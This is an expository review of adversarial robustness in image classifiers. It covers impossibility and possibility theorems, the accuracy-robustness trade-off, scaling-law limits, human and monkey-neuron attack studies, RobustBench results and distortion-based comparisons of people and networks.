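
### Whether photographs fill enough of the space

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to bring the geometry closer to that of natural images. They assumed that a generator turns a list of d random numbers into an image, and that it is smooth, meaning that changing the list by a distance r changes the image by at most L × r, for some constant L.

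Suppose that each picture is generated from a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and that changing the list by some distance changes the picture by at most L times that distance. Any classifier divides the possible lists into categories. Because the lists follow a Gaussian distribution, most of them lie near a border between categories, and smoothness means that the corresponding pictures do too. If no category contains more than half of the pictures, over 80% of them are within 2L of a picture with a different label. If the pictures are scaled to have the same typical length as the lists, about √d, then with d = 10,000 and L = 1, a change of 2L is about 2% of a picture's length.

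This theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, which still has borders between its categories, and some of these small changes might really turn one object into another. The theorem also covers human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made a different assumption, about how widely each category of images is spread. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, all possible images form a cube in n dimensions. U is the highest density that a category reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly throughout it. If the classifier gives the category's label to no more than half of the cube, the share of its images that are either already misclassified or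 become so after a change of length ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread images, U = 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. This change is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The result depends heavily on U. If a category uses only half of the brightness range for each of the 150,528 values, it occupies a fraction 2^−150,528 of the cube, so U is at least 2^150,528. With a U that large, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, the same size as changing every value by a third of the brightness range. The guarantee is also weak for the usual perturbation budget, which limits the change to each pixel value rather than the total length of the change.

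An image chosen uniformly at random from the cube would look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this and showed that more pixels are not a problem in themselves. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling an image's width also doubles the change needed to mislead every possible classifier. The image's length as a vector doubles too, so the relative limit stays the same. Ordinary networks were easier to mislead on the enlarged digits, but the theorem implies that their training was the cause.

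Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. Classifiers were much easier to fool on the photographs, even after adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the photographs' greater variety, which spreads them over more of the space of possible images. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

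*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the images in at least one category are concentrated in an extremely small volume. If an image of a cat is to stay a "cat" after any change of length ε, it must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier labels "cat". In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so the part that lies this far inside is extremely small. For example, a ball in 150,528 dimensions keeps only about 10^−657 of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%.

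Such concentration is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because cats and dogs might be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier exists if each category has its own small region, far enough from the others. The classifier can label everything within ε of the cat region "cat", and do the same for the other categories. They constructed an example of two categories on a sphere for which Shafahi's bound guarantees nothing and a single flat boundary separates them robustly.

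They did not measure whether photographs are concentrated in this way, but inferred it partly from the robustness of human vision. The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* describes several attempts to estimate how concentrated real data sets are, and therefore how much robustness they permit. Gilmer and colleagues made a rough check of this kind on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. The errors of a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so they could have been about five times as far away without becoming rarer. Photographs are much more varied than digits and may leave less room for improvement.

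The geometric proofs therefore do not rule out robust recognition of photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, likewise calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks with random weights, whatever the width of their layers. These untrained networks have not learned any patterns from data, so the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described cannot be the only source of adversarial examples. But the proof does not apply to trained networks, and adversarial training removes some of the vulnerability.

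### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training had made Mądry's network less accurate on unaltered photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a loss may be unavoidable. They proved that it is unavoidable for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones.

- The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability.
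- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each weak feature matches the label's sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time and predicts the label better than the strong feature. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that average from around +0.03 to around −0.03, which makes its sign nearly always wrong. The same change has almost no effect on the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

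A classifier might combine the features in some cleverer way, but the theorem covers every possible classifier. If accuracy on unaltered cases is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Counting cases shows why. Out of 100 cases, the strong feature is right in 95 and wrong in 5. A classifier that makes only one mistake must get at least 4 of those 5 right, so when the two kinds of feature disagree, it has to follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. The attacker shifts the weak features in the other 95 cases, which makes these cases statistically identical to ones in which the strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times out of five, so it gets at most a fifth of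 the 95, or 19, right. In the remaining 5 cases, the attack makes all the features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right only by making more mistakes on unaltered cases, which would lower its score on the 95.

A less accurate classifier can be much more robust. A classifier that is 96% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More training data would not remove the conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the task. Experiments showed a similar pattern. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially for MNIST digits, but reduced it when there were many.

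The proof relies on the strong feature being wrong in 5% of cases, with no other robust feature to correct it. For photographs, this would mean that in some pictures every robust feature points to the wrong category and only faint patterns point to the right one. If an object's outline, parts and visible markings together were always enough to identify it, p would be 1 and the theorem would set no limit.

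### How far apart the categories are

A conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable if images from different categories are so close together that a perturbation within the allowed budget can turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested for this in four data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For every image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

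| Data set | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images that were very noisy or appeared more than once. In all four sets, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

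Yang and colleagues then proved that this separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the category whose images are closest. In CIFAR-10, a picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from everything else. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from everything else, so its label stays the same. In general, if the categories are at least 2r apart, the label stays the same under any change up to r.

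In Tsipras's artificial task, by contrast, the categories overlap. The weak features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so any combination of their values could come from either label. Yang's measurements therefore suggest that the trade-off theorem does not apply to these benchmarks. The team concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

But the distance between categories shows only that robust accuracy is possible on the measured images, not that a network could learn a rule that also works on others. Two different photographs nearly always differ a great deal in at least one pixel. If someone gave CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, the categories would therefore still be well separated, as long as the set contained no near-copies. A robust classifier for those photographs would still exist, but it would be useless on new ones.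 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite collections of images and not the full range of images that each category could contain.

In practice, the three most robust training methods they tested, including adversarial training, performed much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap, particularly for two of the methods. This makes it more likely that the difficulty lies in learning a robust classifier from a limited number of examples.

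### How much data, computation and network size robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a simple distribution, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning one that is merely accurate. This gap holds for any training algorithm or type of model. They also found a similar gap in experiments on popular image data sets.

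Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved a more extreme result. For any number of training examples, there is a set of tasks on which no learning algorithm achieves an average robust accuracy above 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn.

For a training set of a million examples, each input in their construction has 26 strong features, each either +1 or −1, and one very faint feature. A rule chosen at random assigns a label to each of the 2^26 (about 67 million) combinations of strong features. The faint feature is a tiny positive number for one label and a tiny negative number for the other.

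A network can be right every time by using the sign of the faint feature, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A robust network has to use the strong features, and a million examples cover at most 1.5% of their combinations. Because the rule is random, those examples don't help the network classify the remaining combinations, and it can only guess. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.7%. Someone who already knew the rule could classify every input correctly, even after small changes to the features.

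Prach and Lampert also proved that if a robust classifier exists, enough training data will always make it possible to learn one, but the amount needed can be enormous. Suppose a perfect classifier for images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs could withstand changes of 0.1 to every value. Their theorem guarantees 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size after training on 37 × 10^3,072 images. That many images are sufficient for any such task, but an easier task could need far fewer.

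Object recognition is probably much easier than learning a random rule, because photographs of cats have enough in common for a network to learn something about new ones from old ones. Prach and Lampert report that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that networks built for robustness could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new images. Both findings suggest that a shortage of data is part of the problem for real images too, though a less severe one than in the theorem.

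Even with enough data, learning a robust classifier might take an infeasible amount of computing time. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which there is a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn the task if a standard cryptographic assumption is true. Their construction uses pseudo-random generators, whose output no efficient algorithm can tell from random numbers. The task was designed to hide its regularities, but photographs have obvious ones, so the result is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn to classify photographs robustly.

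About n adjustable weights are usually enough to fit n training examples. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a smooth fit, in which small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, needs roughly n × d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the inputs are spread out enough for an isoperimetric inequality to apply.

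For a million images with 150,528 values each, n × d is about 150 billion, which is thousands of times the number of weights in ResNet-50. This rough estimate is probably too high for photographs, which vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. A large network could also fail to be robust, because the theorem gives the number of weights a smooth fit needs but does not guarantee that training will find such a fit.

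### What human vision proves

People recognise objects accurately, and changes too faint to notice seem to make little difference to what they see. If people are this robust, no theorem can correctly rule out a robust classifier for photographs, because human vision would be a counterexample. Pal and colleagues use this argument against the geometric proofs, and Prach and Lampert use it to show that robust classifiers exist for many tasks.

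The argument depends on how robust people are when tested, and attackers normally design their perturbations to mislead networks, not brains. It is also partly true by definition, because people supply the labels for photographs. If a perturbation is too faint to change their answers, the original label still counts as correct and people count as robust. Some of the evidence for human robustness therefore comes from the choice of people as the standard. The argument still has some value, since a machine meant to see what people see has to match those answers.

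Human vision is also compatible with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Someone who cannot tell two similar dog breeds apart may be like a classifier that uses only the strong feature, giving up some accuracy for robustness. At most, human vision proves that robustness is possible at human accuracy, which may be lower than the best networks' accuracy on the same labels.

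The robustness of human vision does not prove that a network can learn to be robust from labelled photographs. In every task that Prach and Lampert constructed, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the training examples contain too little information to find it. A learner that knew the rule in advance would need no examples. Evolution shapes a person's visual system before birth, and children then spend years watching objects move, seeing them from different sides and picking them up, whereas a network may start with random weights and a million labelled pictures. If evolution gives people even a small part of the knowledge about objects that they need, they could become robust with experience that would not be enough for a network without that knowledge.

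## Humans and neurons under adversarial attack, 2018 to 2026

Robustness is harder to test in a person than in a network. An attacker with full access to a network can calculate its gradient and use it to design a perturbation. No one can calculate a person's gradient, so researchers have to design perturbations on a network and then test whether they also mislead people.

Attacks designed on a stand-in for the target are usually weaker than attacks designed on the target itself. This was true for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network even when the stand-in was a separately trained copy, which is a far better substitute for a network than a network is for a brain. If such an attack fails on people, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are robust, because a better attack might have succeeded.

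### Attacks on people

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported that perturbations designed to fool networks could also mislead people who saw a photograph for less than a tenth of a second. They followed each photograph with visual noise and asked people to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This changes the pixels by the same amount but moves the pattern away from the parts of the object it was designed for. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, so the amount of distortion alone cannot explain the effect.

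The perturbations were large, changing each pixel value by up to 32/255. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker allowed to make changes this large could fool people just by pasting another object into the picture.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess the label that a network gives to an adversarial image. One of their eight experiments used "fooling images" made by Nguyen and colleagues, such as the red stitching that AlexNet labelled "baseball". People chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label about 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could evidently see some of the features that the network had used. But people could see that the stitching had more to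 do with baseballs than with an unrelated object without mistaking it for a baseball. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) later found much weaker agreement with other images and other choices of labels.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used much smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time. They perturbed one copy of a photograph, for example of a vase, towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. The bias was slight and the choice was forced, and people could still see that both pictures showed a vase. But the result suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to the faint patterns that mislead networks.

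The largest effects came from perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly changed how people categorised an image, while perturbations of the same size made with adversarially trained networks often changed it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that people may be unable to categorise such images correctly even with extra time.

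This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and non-robust features, since an attacker has to alter features that people also use to mislead a robust network. It also means that people had seemed so robust in earlier tests partly because the attacks came from networks that modelled human vision poorly.

### Attacks on single neurons

Guo and colleagues attacked the brain more directly by recording from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a monkey. They measured how much a small perturbation could change the response at each site:

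s(ε) = average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r(x) is the site's response to image x, δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its length, √(Σδ²). σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered photographs. Dividing by σ allows comparison between a neural site, whose response is measured in spikes per second, and a network unit, whose activation has no natural scale. A sensitivity of 1 means the perturbation can shift the response by one standard deviation.

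The perturbations were very small. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change, with a length of 1.73. In a separate test, people judged whether two images shown in quick succession were identical. With perturbations of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

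Random perturbations of this size would almost certainly miss the worst case, and the team could not calculate the monkey's gradient. They therefore trained a network to imitate the 21 sites and improved it over six days of recording.

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a layer that predicted the response at each site.
2. For each site, they used projected gradient descent on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower the response as much as possible.
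3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for a tenth of a second each and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the model on the day's recordings and used it to attack new photographs the next day.

The attacks became more effective as the model improved. For perturbations of length 1, the effect on the neurons was 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

By the last day, the IT sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison also favoured the neurons, because Guo and colleagues attacked the network units using their true gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts, but attacked the neurons through an imperfect model. The measured sensitivity of the neurons is therefore a lower bound. For these reasons, the team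 thinks robust networks may already match the monkey's neurons.

Small perturbations could change a site's apparent category preference. On average, a perturbation of length 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its most preferred category. At length 10, the average rate reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like members of the preferred categories.

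Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile such sensitive neurons with apparently stable perception. Perception may be less stable than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons in IT or in a later area. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because each attack was designed to change the response at one site and the team did not test what the monkey recognised. Changing an object's apparent identity might require coordinated changes in many neurons, which could be much harder to achieve within the same limit on changes to the image. The data also come from only 21 sites.

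### How far adversarial training can go

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached only 71%, although ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more training images would close the gap. To find out, they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a network's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. One of them has this form when the training images are of perfect quality:

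L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on the test, which includes attacked images. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to real training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E, the irreducible loss, stays the same.

CIFAR-10 has far too few photographs for such a study, so the team used synthetic ones from image generators. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million images. Because poor synthetic images limit what a network can learn, they also made B and E depend on image quality.

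According to the laws, the previous record holder was too large and had trained on too few images. The team therefore used about the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It beat the older network by about one percentage point. Their best network, which used more computation, classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%.

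But the laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation is available. With training images of perfect quality, two versions of the law put the irreducible loss at 0.48 and 0.52. They predict losses of 0.53 and 0.56 after 10^25 arithmetic operations, so most of the possible improvement would have happened by then.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations. Running that many operations on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would take about 3,000 years. The estimate is hundreds of millions of times the number of operations used to train their best network, which was a little over 10^21.

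It also extrapolates far beyond the data. The experiments used a little over 10^22 operations in total and tested one family of convolutional networks with one basic training method. The formula fits the measured range well, but a different architecture or training method could have a different irreducible loss. The team concludes that progress needs more efficient methods, because making the current ones larger would be impractical.

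### What people see in the attacked images

A limit of 90% could come from a fault in the networks or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To find out, three team members labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, labelled them too.

| Observer | Accuracy on the 2,629 images that misled the network | Estimated accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images |
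|---|---|---|
| Best network | 0% | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | 44.12% | 85.31% |
| Average of three people | about 64% | 90.46% |

To estimate the accuracy of people and GPT-4 in the last column, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that both would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly. No one labelled those images. The estimated human accuracy of 90.46% means 9,046 correct answers out of 10,000. Subtracting the 7,371 assumed to be correct leaves 1,675 correct answers for the 2,629 images that people did label, or about 64%. If people had mislabelled 5% of the other 7,371, their overall accuracy would have been about 87%.

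Some of the errors would probably have happened without an attack. The three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If this means 25 percentage points, they misnamed about 11% of the originals, which is plausible because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. They also labelled the originals second, so having seen the attacked versions may have helped them.

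The 90.46% is better understood as an estimate of how often the original object is still visible. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure human robust accuracy. AutoAttack searched for changes that would mislead the network. An attack designed for people could lower their accuracy at least as much with the same perturbation budget, and perhaps much more.

The team calls an image invalid when the object is no longer visible. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four observers, including GPT-4, gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

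Invalid images also weaken an argument that robust classification of CIFAR-10 must be possible. Yang and colleagues had found that the closest training images with different labels differed by nearly seven times the usual attack budget. But an attacker can change what a picture shows without turning it into another picture in the dataset. Making a blurry horse look more like a deer can apparently take a change of less than 8/255 per pixel value. A network that gave such an image its original label would count as robust, although most people would disagree with that label.

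Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The human figure was bound to rise, since the team used the same people's answers to decide which images to remove. The network's figure is more informative because it suggests that invalid images account for only about six of the 26 percentage points between the network's original robust accuracy and 100%.

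The human estimate comes from only three people, all researchers on the project, who looked at images made by one attack on one network. The estimate and the predicted plateau are both near 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues regard as support for both, but the match could be partly accidental. Gaziv's results suggest that perturbations designed for more robust networks also mislead people more. If so, the number of invalid images may grow as networks improve. The team has put some of the images in an online quiz so that other people can add to the estimate.

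### The best robust accuracies so far

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and records the results of stronger attacks. They generally exclude defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because such defences often only hide the gradient.

In April 2026, Bartoldson's 2024 network still ranked first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71%. A network trained with Mądry's method scored 44.04% on the same test, and an ordinary network scored 0%.

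The network in second place is a modified version of Bartoldson's. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack that replaced the gradient of the added component with an approximation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer models may mean that progress has slowed, or that fewer researchers now work on this data set or submit their results.

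Researchers test ImageNet networks with a smaller perturbation budget, 4/255, so the scores are hard to compare with those for CIFAR-10. In mid-2024 the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard was 59.56%. Researchers have since reported higher figures in their own tests after training on much more data. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported an improvement of 11.4 percentage points over the previous record using web data. In 2025 *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported 71.54% under AutoAttack and attributed this largely to synthetic images and larger networks. Results from the leaderboard and the two papers are directly comparable only where the budgets and test images are the same.

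Learning from more varied images does not by itself make image-text models robust. GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12% of the images that misled Bartoldson's network, 20 percentage points below people's accuracy, although the attack did not use GPT-4. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so this figure may not apply to current models, but the attacks by Fox and colleagues also worked on some later models.

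Adversarial training can help these models too. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's image network to give a perturbed image nearly the same output that the original CLIP gave the unperturbed one. The output keeps its original format, so the robust network can replace the original inside a larger model, such as the question-answering model LLaVA, and the rest of that model doesn't need to be retrained.

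### Images on which robust networks disagree

Robust accuracy is measured only on images within a small distance of a photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) tested whether robust networks also agree with people about images further away. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

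The team looked for images that would make two of the networks give different answers. They chose a category for each network, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other, and searched for an image x that minimised

−log f₁(lion | x) − log f₂(race car | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to their chosen categories. The total is small only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers. Changing pixels freely could have produced meaningless patterns, so the team instead adjusted the inputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. The results contained object-like forms, though some were strange or hard to describe.

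This produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of networks and the 56 ordered pairs of categories. Sixty people chose between the two categories for a selection of the images, without a time limit, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

Each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way, or when people said they were certain.

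The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The average agreement of the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, however human-like they were. But one network could have agreed with people much more often than the others. To simulate this, Reznik and colleagues generated artificial human answers from one network's predictions, and that network agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of them. In the actual experiment, no network was closer to people than the others.

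Networks agreed with people more often on images they had not been used to make. The four networks scored between 64.6% and 72.0% on images designed to divide other pairs. Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench scored between 60.7% and 73.2% on the whole set, and those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Adversarial training does not directly teach a network where to draw the boundary between lions and race cars for images outside the perturbation budget, so a network can improve on the benchmark without drawing that boundary where people do.

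The comparison is still uneven because the team chose images to expose disagreements between networks but could not search for images on which people would disagree. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that individual people may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because an individual is so hard to attack. The 17 additional networks offer a fairer comparison, since the search targeted neither them nor the participants. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Even this gap may be larger than for ordinary photographs, because every image came from a search for disagreement between robust networks, and the additional networks had similar training.

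## Distorted images and the effect of training data, 2018 to 2026

An adversarial attack is designed for one observer, which makes it hard to compare people and networks fairly. Noise, blur and poor contrast are not tailored to either, so experimenters can show both the same degraded pictures and compare their scores directly. In 2018 people scored higher in most of these comparisons. By 2021 the best networks scored higher in many of them, mainly because they had been trained on far more images. Researchers then had to work out whether the networks had become more robust or whether their training images had simply included the same distortions.

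### Twelve distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. They applied twelve distortions to photographs, most at several strengths. These included noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and high-pass filtering, which keeps fine edges but removes broad areas of light and dark. As with the cue-conflict images, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The experiments took 82,880 trials, with three to six people for each distortion.

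People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and falsely coloured pictures. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on pictures that were noisy, blurred, high-pass filtered or rotated. The networks' errors were also concentrated in fewer categories. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture, while people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories.

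The team then trained copies of ResNet-50 on distorted images. Each one outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on, so neither the architecture nor the training method prevents a network from coping with heavy noise. But this ability did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance on uniform noise.

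Training on more kinds of distortion helped very little. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. This may be because each noise can be removed by a different method. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest intact, so a network can learn to ignore extreme values, but this doesn't help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

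People had probably never seen most of these exact distortions either, so their scores are evidence that general robustness is possible. Geirhos and colleagues also pointed out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train a network on all of them.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured this with error consistency, the agreement between two observers on which images they get right, corrected for chance. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to a questionnaire.

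The correction is needed because two accurate observers will agree on most images even if they work in completely different ways. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the images (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% by chance.

| Out of 100 images | Expected by chance | Observed in this example |
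|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Agreement | 68 | 84 |

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A value of 0 means that the observers agree as often as chance predicts, a negative value means that they agree less often, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so if one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a bottle, they still count as agreeing. A score near 0 is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high score does not prove that they work alike, because different strategies can produce the same errors.

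People do not agree perfectly with one another either. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average agreement between people of about 0.39 on a standard collection of distorted images, which is a realistic upper limit for a model.

The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional networks on cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes. The networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with each other. But on the cue-conflict images and edge drawings, agreement between people and networks was close to zero, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not agree with people more.

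### Accuracy catches up in 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and 17 sets of images. Twelve sets used distortions from the 2018 study, and the other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs restyled as paintings. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials. This time several people saw exactly the same images, which is necessary for measuring error consistency.

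The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the 17 sets. Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained on 300 million images labelled by another network. ViT-L is a large vision transformer.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | about 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
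| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets. ViT-L, trained on 14 million images, did better than people on average, and Noisy Student did much better. The gap in error consistency remained. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but it agreed with people less than the ordinary ResNet-50 did.

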